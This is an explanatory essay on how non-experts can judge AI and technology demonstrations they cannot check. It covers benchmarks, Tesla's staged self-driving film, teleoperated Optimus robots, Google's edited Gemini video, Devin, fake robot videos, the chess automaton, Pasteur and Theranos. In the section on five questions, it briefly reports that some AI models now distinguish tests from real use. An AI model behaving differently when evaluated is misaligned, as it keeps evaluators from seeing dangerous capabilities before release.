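# How Non-Experts Should Judge AI Capability Demonstrations They Cannot Check

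## What an AI demonstration shows and what an outsider cannot check

An AI demonstration is a display that someone arranges to convince an audience that an AI system can do something. Companies and laboratories use videos, stage events, announcements of discoveries and published test scores. Most of the people who have to react are outsiders, who lack the skill, access or time to check for themselves. This problem is older than AI, and much of the useful thinking about it comes from people who studied vacuum pumps, train crashes and aircraft fuel.

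In April 2015, the car-parts company Delphi sent an automated car 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, through 15 states. Glen de Vos of Delphi later told a US Senate committee that the car drove without human input "99 per cent of the time" (quoted in Stilgoe, *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*). If Delphi's account is accurate, software did nearly all the driving. But someone who hears this does not learn where the remaining one per cent fell, which would be 34 miles if measured by distance. The trip was a major achievement if those miles were in car parks and petrol stations, but if they covered every junction where something odd happened, the software had not yet handled the hard part of driving. The listener also does not know whether a second trip would have gone as well, or how the car would have coped with snow.

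A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do in general, over many occasions and some range of conditions, so it goes beyond what anyone saw on one occasion. "This car can drive itself" is a capability claim, while "This car crossed the country" reports an event. The event is evidence for the claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on more than the event itself.

A demonstration also differs from a product in use because the demonstrator picks the conditions. Rogers, in *CES and the Art of the Demo*, recalls building digital media for *Newsweek* and *The Washington Post* in the 1990s, when even the best products could be slow, unreliable and hard to use. The developers knew the weak points, so they wrote routines for trade shows and live television that "cleverly skirted the bumpy patches". They didn't have to fake anything, because the product did work when they followed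 the routine, but a paying customer has no reason to follow it.

### Experiments and displays

In 1988 the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguished experiments, whose result is in doubt when they start, from public displays, whose organisers have rehearsed until they know the result. His two examples were deliberate crashes from 1984, which Collins and Pinch (2002) retell for general readers in *Crash!*

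Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, which made the public uneasy. In July 1984 the board ran an unmanned train with a 140-ton locomotive into a flask at 100 miles per hour while television cameras filmed. Engineers had pressurised the flask to 100 pounds per square inch, and it lost 0.29 pounds per square inch in the crash, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if people still doubted, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". By then the board's engineers had spent about four years on the problem and run more than a hundred tests on components, models and a full-sized flask. The purpose of the crash was to persuade the public, and IFLScience's *On July 17 1984 millions of people tuned in*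 points out that it taught little that conventional tests could not have.

The other crash was an experiment. In December 1984 NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration flew an old Boeing 720 into the Californian desert by remote control. They wanted to learn, among other things, whether an additive that keeps jet fuel from turning into a fine mist would prevent fire after an accident. The team had practised with 14 flights and about 69 approaches to the site, but nobody knew how the fuel would behave. The team planned a level landing with the engines idling, so that posts in the runway would slice open the wings and leave the cabin intact. Instead the aircraft came down left wing first at full throttle. One post cut through an engine and then the fuselage, and firefighters needed more than an hour to put out the blaze. The aviation authority concluded that the additive did not reduce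 the risk of fire enough, although its investigators said it had made the initial fire less intense.

The two crashes were very different as evidence, although they look alike on television, with the technology passing in one and failing in the other. The flask film added almost nothing to what the engineers already knew, but the claim behind it was well supported by a hundred tests that the television audience never saw. The aircraft film recorded a real test, but under conditions that nobody had planned, and a viewer who decided that the additive did nothing went further than the investigators did. Collins's distinction therefore helps an outsider judge how much the event itself adds to the evidence, but it should not be used to sort true claims from false ones.

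Stilgoe applies the distinction to self-driving cars. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged a race for robot vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best of them covered 7 miles of a 150-mile course. Five vehicles finished the following year. Stilgoe counts these races as genuine public experiments and says that later efforts, including Delphi's drive, kept closer control of their uncertainties. Roboticists call such displays "doomed to succeed". An outsider can ask whether the organiser could have failed in public. DARPA's entrants had done so in 2004, which is why the five finishes in 2005 were informative. If Delphi's car had failed halfway, the public might never have heard of the trip.

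### Seeing at second hand

People usually learn about a demonstration from someone else's account of it. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, describes how such accounts became convincing in science through the case of Robert Boyle, who published experiments with an air pump in 1660. The pump was expensive, it leaked, and only a handful existed anywhere during the following decade. Boyle wanted as many witnesses as possible, so he performed trials before gentlemen and professors and published instructions for repeating the work, though few people managed to. His most powerful method, which Shapin calls virtual witnessing, was to describe experiments so clearly that readers felt no need to attend or repeat them. He included a lot of circumstantial detail and paid for engravings of his particular pump that showed even a dead mouse lying in the glass.

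Video gives viewers the same feeling of being present at the event, and does so faster, but they have only the testimony of whoever made the film. Boyle's readers also had to rely on testimony, but he gave them some help in judging it. He thought that a faithful reporter had to describe failed trials and leaking pumps, partly so that readers could see that he was not hiding inconvenient results. He also named the witnesses to his most important experiments and gave their qualifications, so that readers who could not judge the pump could at least judge the people. (Philosophers have written extensively about whether that kind of trust is reasonable.) A launch video can be as vivid as Boyle's reports without showing any failures or naming any witnesses.

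### Why a test score is also an inference

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers compare AI systems. A benchmark score covers many tasks, where a video covers one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that judging capability from a score is still an inference, because it assumes some theory of what being capable at the task means, usually without stating it.

The usual assumption, which comes from a century of testing people, is that a score equals true ability plus random error, so the tester can average over the questions. Item response theory instead considers which questions the test-taker got right. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is $\sigma(a\theta - b)$, where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and $\sigma$ turns any number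 into a probability. Under this theory, equal accuracy can mean unequal ability. Jo and Wilson tried both methods on seven open-source language models and eight tasks. One model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder. The two methods mostly agreed on how the models ranked, so the choice of method affects what a score means more than it affects the ranking.

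A more serious difficulty is that AI systems do not make mistakes at random. Their results shift with the phrasing of a question, with the software settings and with whatever text came earlier in the conversation. Jo and Wilson write the result on question $i$ roughly as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the ability that the tester wants to measure, the next three terms are the shifts due to phrasing, settings and context, and only $\epsilon_i$ is chance. A laboratory that changes the settings can therefore raise the score while $\theta_i$ stays where it was. The paper proposes an "Evaluation Card" on which testers would state what a higher score is supposed to mean and which of these factors they held fixed.

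Jo and Wilson discuss the objection that engineers use benchmarks for quick, rough comparisons and need no theory for that. This seems right for engineers. Problems arise when someone uses the score to make a claim about general progress, which is how outsiders nearly always read a score in a press release.

### Five questions

Between what a viewer sees and the capability claim that a company wants the viewer to accept, there are five separate things to ask.

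1. Did it happen as shown? A film of a car parking itself may join the best parts of several takes.
2. Did the system do it unaided? A robot that folds a shirt may have a person steering its arms from the next room, as has happened in staged robot videos.
3. How often does it succeed? The car that parks neatly on film may have hit the kerb on nine earlier attempts.
4. On what other tasks? Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe leading systems that answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to count the objects in a picture.
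5. Does it hold in ordinary use? On one highway a large moth blocked the radar of a Tesla and its driver-assistance system malfunctioned, which is not something that anyone would put in a demonstration.

An honest demonstrator can answer the first two questions with an uncut recording and a frank account of who was involved. The third needs records that usually only the developer holds, and even a long demonstration is very unlikely to reveal rare failures. Stilgoe quotes a Toyota engineer who said that in some ways the worst case is a car that needs its driver once every 200,000 miles. At that rate, Delphi could have repeated its coast-to-coast trip 58 times and still not have driven the average distance to a first failure. The fifth question can be harder to answer for AI than for other machines, because some AI models now distinguish tests from real use. According to Bengio and colleagues,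 this has become more common, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

### What the public, journalists and policymakers can do

Outsiders differ in what they can do about an unanswered question. A member of the public can mostly only wait, but waiting can settle the question. In late 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that one of the company's cars would drive from Los Angeles to New York without human input by the end of 2017. The year ended without the drive, so anyone who had put off a decision until then had the answer. Waiting works less well for people who share a road with the cars, because they are part of the trial whether or not they believe the claim.

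Journalists can ask how many attempts there were, who was in the car, and what that person did during the one per cent, and they can decline to run the story if they get no answers. They can also compare what a company tells different audiences. Stilgoe found conflicting descriptions of Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. A technology reporter called it "a giant leap toward full autonomy", while the company was describing its innovations to regulators as "baby steps".

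Policymakers can compel companies to hand over information that a reporter could not get by asking. After a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, the US road-safety regulator demanded from Tesla data on all of its cars, customer complaints, legal claims, a log of all testing and modification during Autopilot's development, and a full engineering account of how the system worked. But compulsion has limits. The separate board that investigated the crash got enough data from the car to establish that the car had not detected the truck in its path, but not enough to establish why.

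### Credulity and dismissal

That crash also shows most plainly the harm that credulity, believing a demonstration or a claim that shows little, can do. Joshua Brown, a Tesla enthusiast who believed the car could drive itself, spent 37 and a half minutes on Autopilot and had his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. Investigators calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck. Other things contributed (the Florida police blamed the truck driver, and Tesla said that the person at the wheel remained responsible for safe driving), and a single death doesn't show whether Autopilot was safer than ordinary driving. But people learn to stop watching a system that works almost every time. For people who never use the product, the harm is usually lost money or a policy built around an ability that does not exist.

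Dismissal, the opposite error, means rejecting a demonstration that shows a real ability. It is easy to mistake for caution. Someone who saw the best vehicle in the 2004 desert race stop after 7 miles and dismissed the whole enterprise had sound, honestly produced evidence, but was proved wrong a year later. This error is more likely with AI because the evidence goes out of date so quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

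Distance from the work encourages both mistakes. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that the further people are from scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks to them, so outsiders can end up more certain than the scientists. When policymakers are too certain either way, other people bear the consequences. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early on AI may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

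## Hidden operators and edited footage in robot and AI demonstrations

A demonstration is staged when someone arranges it so that viewers draw a false conclusion about how the result came about. Rehearsal alone doesn't make a demonstration staged, since the products in Rogers's trade-show routines did do what the audience saw. In the cases that follow, viewers were wrong about what they were seeing, such as whether a person was moving the robot's arm. People still disagree about whether some of the organisers meant to mislead anyone, and a few of the defences are good.

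### A chess player inside a cabinet

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, presented a chess-playing machine to the Empress Maria Theresa in Vienna. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress sat behind a cabinet 3.5 feet long, 2 feet deep and 2.5 feet high. Before each performance Kempelen opened the cabinet doors to show spectators what looked like clockwork. He then closed them and the figure played a challenger, moving the pieces with its left arm and usually winning. If an opponent made an illegal move, the figure shook its head and put the piece back. Spectators who suspected a trick with magnets could bring their own magnets.

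A strong chess player was hidden in the cabinet. Mitchell, who knew the interior because his father was the machine's last private owner, published the full explanation in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine. The bottom drawer stopped well short of the back, leaving room for the operator's legs. His seat ran on greased rails, so he could sit behind dummy machinery in the smaller compartment while the exhibitor showed the audience the larger one, then slide across before the exhibitor held a light behind the smaller one to prove that it was empty.

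The operator followed the game by watching the small iron disc that hung under each square of the chessboard. A magnet inside each chessman pulled up the disc beneath it. When the opponent lifted a piece, its disc dropped and swung, and when he put the piece down, another disc rose. The operator copied the move onto a small board of his own and moved the figure's arm with a pantograph, a linkage of rods that reproduces a movement in another place. He also started noisy wheels for effect.

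Many people guessed that someone was inside the machine, but they got the details wrong or could not prove it. Philip Thicknesse, an English sceptic, decided in the 1780s that the operator was a child. Robert Willis, later an engineer, noticed in 1821 that the number of moves did not depend on how far the exhibitor had wound the clockwork, and he showed that a grown man could fit inside. Edgar Allan Poe, who saw the machine in Virginia, concluded that its operations were "regulated by mind, and by nothing else" (quoted in Andrews), partly because he wrongly believed that a real chess machine would never lose.

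The most direct evidence of a hidden operator had almost no effect. During a performance in hot weather in Baltimore in 1827, the operator became faint, and two boys on a nearby roof saw him climb out of the cabinet. The *Baltimore Gazette* reported it on its front page, but a more prestigious Washington newspaper dismissed the story as a publicity trick by the machine's owner, Johann Mälzel, and his business hardly suffered. The accurate accounts of the mechanism came from insiders. A French magazine article of 1834 probably drew on a former operator, and Mitchell's account came later. Chess masters had apparently known for years, and Linda Hall Library compares them to magicians keeping a colleague's secret.

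Kempelen has a defence too. According to Mitchell, he told people that the machine was a "bold and fortunate illusion", but the public insisted on believing that it could think. Yet Kempelen had also designed an inspection solely to make people think the cabinet held only machinery, letting them look through every door in an order he controlled.

### A person steering from outside the frame

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. Roboticists have used it since the 1940s, according to Quartz.

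In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a short video of Optimus, Tesla's human-shaped robot, folding a black shirt, with the caption "Optimus folds a shirt". The robot was copying the movements of a person just out of frame. Viewers worked this out because a gloved hand kept appearing at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's hand. The Independent's *Musk’s video of Tesla robot folding shirts* reports that about half an hour after posting, Musk added an "important note" that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. He also said that it would eventually manage without a fixed table and a box holding only one shirt, which suggests that the set-up had made the task easier.

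Musk's note came after observers had called him out, according to New Atlas' *Busted*. If so, it is evidence that viewers were alert, not that Tesla was candid.

The second Optimus case was a live event, where guests saw the robots in person rather than on video. On 10 October 2024 Tesla invited investors, analysts and fans to a film studio near Los Angeles, where robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with them. Musk told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn, but he did not mention human help in his webcast remarks. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests. The same people said that the robots walked under their own control.

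Some guests found out about the human help that night by asking. When one asked the robot behind the bar, a voice replied, "Today, I am assisted by a human. I'm not yet fully autonomous," according to Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*. Within days, Bloomberg published a fuller account from insiders. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that Milan Kovac, a Tesla engineer, then wrote publicly that "of course they were human assisted to some extent". But Gene Munster, who runs an investment firm and follows such companies professionally, said he had been "fooled".

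Tesla's defence is stronger than the headlines suggested. Kovac said that about 20 robots walked and danced on their own for four hours, according to Notebookcheck. The NESS (2024), a sceptics' society, points out that Tesla apparently never said outright that the robots were fully autonomous, and that the operators did not lie when guests asked them. It adds that heavy autonomous machines in a crowd would have been dangerous, which is a good reason to use operators but not to keep quiet about them. Many guests did not feel misled, according to TechSpot. One of Bloomberg's sources said Tesla used operators because Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand and the software wasn't ready.

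Another defence is that teleoperation is itself an engineering achievement. Rev Lebaredian, a vice-president at the chip company Nvidia, argued this in Business Insider's *Don't 'demean' Tesla's bots, even if they were piloted by humans* (2024). He said that mapping a person's movements onto a robot that is moving among other people takes sophisticated AI, and that teleoperation shows the body can do the work once software can replace the operator. Musk is a large customer of Nvidia, so Lebaredian is not a neutral judge. But he seems right about the body, since a robot that pours a drink under remote control has hands that can pour one. People who dismiss the whole evening because the robots had human operators miss that.

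The evening didn't show the ability Musk was describing. A robot that can babysit or fetch the groceries has to decide for itself what to do next, and at the party people were often making those decisions for the robots. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, concluded that he had watched a demonstration of "degrees of freedom and agility", and the evidence supports little more than that. Tesla responded to the controversy with another film, of Optimus exploring a Tesla building autonomously. The film may well have been accurate, but viewers were again relying on Tesla's account of how it was made.

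Since then, people have sometimes suspected hidden operators without firm evidence. In December 2025 an Optimus robot handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami knocked some off the table, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. People online thought it was copying an operator who was pulling off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, wrote that nobody knew what had happened, and Tesla did not immediately respond. Two months earlier, Musk had said that a clip of Optimus practising martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated". The suspicion and Musk's statement could both be correct, because they concern different occasions.

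Musk himself echoed the sceptics in October 2026, saying that nearly all the complex robot demonstrations people now see are choreographed in advance and run by remote control, according to 中国蓝新闻's *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (2026), a Chinese news item. He said that a robot with real AI has to cope with situations it has not met before. He is well placed to know, but Tesla also benefits if people distrust its rivals' videos.

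### What a film can leave out

Tesla's nearly four-minute film from 2016 shows a car navigating side streets, a highway and a car park while the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel (Fortune, 2023). The film opens with a statement that he is "only there for legal reasons" and that "the car is driving itself". Musk wrote on Twitter, "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

Tesla's engineers had already made a three-dimensional map of the route from a house in Menlo Park to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had taken over during test runs. The car hit a fence when the team tried to show it parking itself with nobody inside. It also stopped at red lights and moved off at green ones, which the system Tesla had released to customers could not do.

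In late 2021 *The New York Times* described how Tesla made the film, but the allegations of staging rested on anonymous sources until a Tesla engineer's testimony became public, according to *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*. Ashok Elluswamy, who was an engineer on the Autopilot team in 2016 and later ran its software, was the first Tesla employee to confirm how the company made the film. Lawyers questioned him under oath in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters obtained the transcript, and its report appears in Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), published when the film was more than six years old.

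Elluswamy defended the video, testifying that it was intended "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Companies often film prototypes, which is fine if viewers know what they are watching. But according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Staged 2016 Self-Driving Demo Video, Senior Engineer Testifies*, Musk had asked for a "demonstration of the system's capabilities". Bloomberg later obtained internal emails in which Musk said he would tell viewers that the film showed what the car would do in future, though his tweet was in the present tense.

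A Florida judge similarly observed that the film lacked "any indication that the video is aspirational", in a ruling that ArenaEV quotes. An appeal court reversed that ruling in February 2025, and Tesla's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, says in *Appellate Victory on Tesla's Autopilot Technology* (2025) that the company's aspirational statements have since proved true. Even if they have, someone who bought a car in 2016 because of the film did not get what it showed.

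In December 2023, Google released a video introducing Gemini, its new AI model. The video showed a person's hands drawing pictures and playing games on a table while a voice chatted with the model, which seemed to watch and answer immediately. It had about 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

Google's staff filmed the hands, picked out still frames, showed these to Gemini and typed their questions, so the model was not responding to video or speech. According to an article on Assembly, they then edited together the best exchanges and added the voice. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson brought this to public attention by asking Google about the film. A spokesperson told her that the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to a passage that OSnews reproduces.

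Google had already published much of this. A blog post released with the film explained how the company had made it, and the video's description mentioned that delays and answers had been shortened. Even the opening text referred to showing the model "a series of images". But these disclosures did not work very well. Pixel Envy's writer knew about the note on delays and still took the film for a real conversation that Google had sped up (*Google's Tricky Gemini Demo*). That was a reasonable reading, because admitting to one edit seems to imply that there were no larger ones.

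Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, said the film was "completely real" apart from some shortening (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Olson's account does not contradict her if she meant that Gemini had produced the answers. Google also pointed to a site showing people how to get similar answers with their own photographs. But much of the difficulty in watching a pair of hands lies in noticing which moment matters, and Google's staff had done that by picking the frames before the model saw anything. The film was good evidence that Gemini could reason about pictures, but no evidence that it could follow events as they happened.

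### A real result with the wrong description

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a programming assistant that it called the first AI software engineer. In one video, "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", Devin appeared to take and complete a job from Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers. Cognition told viewers they could watch Devin get paid for doing work, and some programmers said their careers were over.

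Devin really was writing and running code, and no one has shown that there was a hidden operator, but the problem was how Cognition described the film. Carl Brown, a veteran developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the footage with Cognition's claims in April. The customer's advertisement was visible, and Devin had not done what it asked for. Devin did find and fix errors, but probably in code it had written itself. The film made the job look quick, but the timestamps on Devin's messages showed that it stretched over more than six hours and into the next day. Brown did the requested task in about half an hour. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, and TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* summarise his main criticisms.

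All of Brown's evidence was in Cognition's own video, where anyone could pause and see it, but only viewers who could read the code could tell that the errors were Devin's own. The 80 Level reporter who covered the dispute acknowledged not being a software engineer. Readers who couldn't read the code were therefore trusting Brown instead of Cognition. That was reasonable, because he had told everyone where to look and thousands of programmers could have contradicted him. He also uses and likes AI programming tools, so he was not looking for reasons to dismiss this one.

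Cognition had also given some grounds for caution. According to *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, a report by users who later tried Devin on more than 20 of their own tasks, the company had said that it could resolve 13.86 per cent of a set of real software problems from start to finish. A careful reader of that figure would have expected Devin to fail most of the time, but the film gave the impression that it would usually succeed.

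Brown's critique was about one product in the spring of 2024, which was too little to conclude that software could not do such jobs. The Upwork job took Brown about half an hour, and Bengio and colleagues reported that by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of that length.

### Events that never happened

By 2026, people could use AI to make a video of a robot without having one. Beijing held the World Humanoid Robot Games from 22 to 26 August that year, and a video that appeared to show one of the races spread online. Someone had generated the whole scene with AI, and the race it showed never took place.

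Anika K (2026), in *AI-Generated Video Shared To Show a Race*, describes how the Indian news site The Quint traced the video. The site's fact-checkers first tried programs that estimate whether a video is AI-generated, but these failed, probably because the scene had no human faces. They then ran still images from the video through another program, which rated them as very likely artificial. The uploader settled the matter, having written in the comments that the video was AI-generated and confirming it when The Quint asked.

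A month later, videos were circulating of a humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown running from police through crowded streets and vaulting over obstacles. Some had captions in the style of television news. One post read, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found that many of these videos were AI-generated too, and listed signs that viewers could have spotted. A word painted on the road was "ARECN", with the R upside down, and a corner shop was called "Policeice". The robot moved like a human athlete, possibly because the makers had used film of one as a template. Some posts carried tags such as "AIVideo".

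These films differ from the other cases because no company was promoting a product. Several of the people who posted them barely hid that they were fake, but the labels were lost as others shared the videos. The films still affect how people judge real demonstrations. The Beijing games did take place, but someone who learns that a clip of robots racing there was fake may doubt the genuine footage too. Odd lettering is a poor long-term guide to whether a video is fake, because it is a fault of particular video generators and their makers have good reason to fix it.

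### What exposed each case

The table sets out how the truth emerged in the cases where someone established it.

| Case | First public sign | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess automaton, 1770 | Spectators' guesses | Accounts from people who knew the interior | 64 to 87 years |
| Optimus folding a shirt, 2024 | A gloved hand in the picture | Musk's own note | About half an hour |
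| Optimus at the studio, 2024 | A robot's answer to a guest | Insiders, then a Tesla engineer | Less than a week |
| Tesla's driving film, 2016 | Anonymous sources in the press | Testimony under oath | More than six years |
| Gemini film, 2023 | Google's own blog post | Google's answer to a columnist | Days |
| Devin film, 2024 | A programmer's review | The same review | About a month |
| Robot race, 2026 | The uploader's comment | The uploader's reply to a fact-checker | About a week |

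An ordinary viewer could spot the problem by watching carefully in only one of these seven cases, the shirt, and only by luck. If the camera had been slightly to one side, the glove would have stayed out of sight. (The runaway medical robots, with their misspelt shop signs, would be a second case.) Watching also exposed the Devin film, but only because the viewer was a programmer willing to spend hours on it. In Tesla's driving film there was probably nothing to notice, because the film didn't show the map that engineers had made beforehand or the runs in which a driver had to take over.

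Looking for slips also produces false, or at least unproved, accusations. TechSpot's reporter took the bartending robot's stumble over the word "autonomous" as a giveaway, reasoning that a true robot wouldn't do that. The conclusion was correct, but it rested on an assumption about how machines behave, as Poe's did when he decided that a real chess machine could not lose. Such assumptions go out of date as machines improve. The gesture in Miami is more suggestive than a stumble, but what happened there is still not known.

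Asking worked surprisingly often. A guest asked a robot whether someone was controlling it, a columnist asked Google how it had made a film, and a fact-checker asked an uploader where a video came from. All three got truthful answers. The organisers had been willing to let people believe something false, but neither they nor their staff told an outright lie when asked directly. Most viewers have no chance to ask, but journalists can send one email before publishing their first story, asking whether anyone was controlling the system and exactly what input it received. In the Gemini case, journalists could also have read Google's blog post.

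Asking the organiser will not help if it has already made a definite statement and means to stick to it. Tesla had told viewers in writing that the car was driving itself, and the rest of the story came out only through leaks and then a lawsuit. Insiders and courts produce the best evidence because they can describe what happened off camera, but viewers can't control when that evidence appears. Elluswamy's testimony came from a lawsuit over a death on the road, and without that lawsuit the public might still have only anonymous accounts.

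Watching is also probably less reliable than the table suggests, because the table includes only stagings that somebody exposed. It omits any that left no visible slip and whose insiders kept quiet, so ordinary viewers probably catch a smaller share of all stagings than the one in seven recorded here. Someone who studies a robot film closely and finds nothing wrong can rule out a clumsy fake, but has learned much less about whether a person was steering the robot.

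## Staged demonstrations in biotechnology

In biology, the step that matters often happens inside an animal, a cartridge or a cell, where even people standing a metre away cannot see it. Guests at Tesla's studio party could at least ask a robot whether someone was steering it. A vaccine trial in 1881, a blood-testing company in the 2010s and a cloning laboratory in 2004 and 2005 all convinced well-informed people who were wrong about how the results were produced. Yet the vaccine worked, and one of the cloning claims was true.

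### Pasteur's sheep at Pouilly-le-Fort

Anthrax was killing large numbers of French sheep when Louis Pasteur announced in February 1881 that he could weaken the bacterium and use it as a vaccine. He weakened it by growing it at 42 to 43°C in contact with air, and attributed the effect to oxygen. The Agricultural Society of Melun, near Paris, proposed a public test on the farm of Hippolyte Rossignol, a vet who did not believe in the germ theory of disease.

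Pasteur's *Vaccinating for Anthrax on a Large Scale and Successfully* sets out the agreement he made with the society on 28 April. His team would vaccinate 25 sheep twice and leave 25 unvaccinated, then inject all fifty with virulent anthrax. Ten more would receive neither vaccine nor anthrax. The agreement also stated in advance that, of the fifty injected with anthrax, every unvaccinated sheep would die and every vaccinated one would live, which gave the audience a definite result to check.

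The two sides later replaced two of the sheep with goats and added ten cattle. On 5 and 17 May the team vaccinated 24 sheep, a goat and six cattle. On 31 May it gave virulent anthrax to these animals and to an unvaccinated group of 24 sheep, a goat and four cattle, alternating between the groups. By the end of 2 June the unvaccinated goat and all 24 unvaccinated sheep were dead. The unvaccinated cattle survived with fever and large swellings, while all the vaccinated animals seemed healthy. One vaccinated ewe died a day later, but she was carrying a fetus that had been dead for about two weeks.

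If the vaccine had done nothing and 25 of the 50 sheep and goats had died at random, the chance that exactly the unvaccinated ones died would have been about one in 126 trillion. The sceptics had taken precautions. According to Prabhu's *Scrutiny or public spectacle?* (2026), Rossignol chose the animals himself and observed them throughout. A review in the London Review of Books describes a vet who shook the tubes of virulent anthrax in case Pasteur meant to inject some sheep from the top of the liquid and others from the bottom. But nobody checked how Pasteur's team had made the vaccine.

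### What the notebooks revealed

The team had weakened the bacteria with potassium bichromate, an antiseptic, instead of the oxygen method. Pasteur's assistant Charles Chamberland had developed the process. According to Simonet's *Charles Chamberland, le bras droit de Louis Pasteur, rue d'Ulm* (2023), Pasteur's nephew Adrien Loir disclosed this in a 1938 book. Pasteur had told his family never to show anyone his laboratory notebooks, but his grandson gave them to the French national library in 1964. The historian Gerald Geison used them to confirm the switch in *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995).

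According to Sturdy's review, *Gerald L Geison, The private science of Louis Pasteur*, Geison attributes this to rivalry. Henri Toussaint, a professor at the veterinary school in Toulouse, had already tried to make an anthrax vaccine with a different antiseptic, carbolic acid. Geison argues that Pasteur wanted his vaccine to look like the product of his own research on oxygen so that he would not have to share the credit.

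The chemist Max Perutz defended Pasteur in The New York Review of Books in December 1995. He argued that Pasteur never publicly said that air had weakened the trial vaccine, and that the difference hardly mattered because air and bichromate both work by oxidation. He also denied that Pasteur owed Toussaint anything, since carbolic acid kills the bacteria whereas Chamberland's treatment left them alive. Geison replied there in April 1996 that carbolic acid does not always kill them, because the effect depends on the concentration. In a later letter to the magazine, William Summers of Yale objected that Perutz was applying modern chemistry to 1881, when Pasteur's circle thought of bichromate as an antiseptic and so as quite different from air.

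Perutz seems to be right that Pasteur avoided a plain falsehood, since Pasteur's published report calls the first injection only "an attenuated anthrax virus". But the two vaccines were not interchangeable in the spring of 1881. Smith (2005), in *Wanted, an Anthrax vaccine*, notes that the notebooks record inconclusive trials of the oxygen vaccine while the bichromate one was working in small tests. Pasteur also cared about the difference. Cavaillon and Legout (2022), in *Louis Pasteur*, report that he had forbidden his assistants to publish the antiseptic method in his lifetime until they found a way to do it with oxygen.

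Perutz's other argument was that the vaccine later succeeded. By 1894 farmers had vaccinated 3.4 million sheep, and about 1 per cent of these died of anthrax, compared with 9 per cent of unvaccinated sheep. These figures are much better evidence of the vaccine's practical usefulness than a single farm demonstration, but it is less clear which method they support. Perutz says farmers used the oxygen vaccine, while Prabhu, drawing on a 2026 paper by two epidemiologists, says the mass-produced vaccine was the chemical one.

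The secrecy caused problems for other scientists. Robert Koch, Pasteur's German rival, complained in 1882 that Pasteur had described his vaccines too vaguely for anyone to repeat the work. Vets in Turin found that a vaccine Pasteur had sent them did not protect their sheep, and Pasteur blamed the way they had tested it. In 1887 a vaccination campaign run from Odessa killed 3,549 sheep, four-fifths of those treated. These failures show how much depended on preparing the vaccine correctly, and Pasteur kept the method of preparation secret. They do not show that Pouilly-le-Fort was a fluke, and Loir successfully vaccinated 400,000 sheep in Australia.

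### The demonstration room at Theranos

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded, promised hundreds of blood tests from a finger prick. Holmes showed potential investors the company's desktop analysers, and a technician drew blood from their fingers. Staff then either put the sample into a machine or took it away, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). The visitors believed Theranos's own machines were testing their blood, but the company often used analysers made by other firms.

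Much of what is known about the software comes from Daniel Edlin, a former manager who helped arrange these visits and testified at Holmes's trial in 2021. In emails from August 2013, quoted by Prison Professors, Edlin expected staff to collect samples and process them separately in the laboratory. A developer added that the machines should run a "demo app", which "shields protocol failures from the client". A prosecutor asked whether this meant that a machine that had failed to produce a result would still appear to be working, and Edlin said, "Right." The software also had a "null protocol" setting, under which the machine did not analyse the sample.

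So visitors could watch a machine apparently processing their blood while the real test took place on another company's equipment in another room. In another 2013 email, managers told Edlin to change or remove certain results from demonstrations, according to CBS News. An innocent explanation for some of this was that laboratory experts wanted to check results before visitors saw them. That might justify a delay, but it does not explain why the screen had to hide errors.

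The US financial regulator, the SEC (2018), alleged that Theranos's own analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered patients. Theranos ran another 50 to 60 on commercial machines it had modified, according to the part of the complaint that BioPharma Dive quotes. Its newer device, the miniLab, never tested a patient's sample in the company's clinical laboratory.

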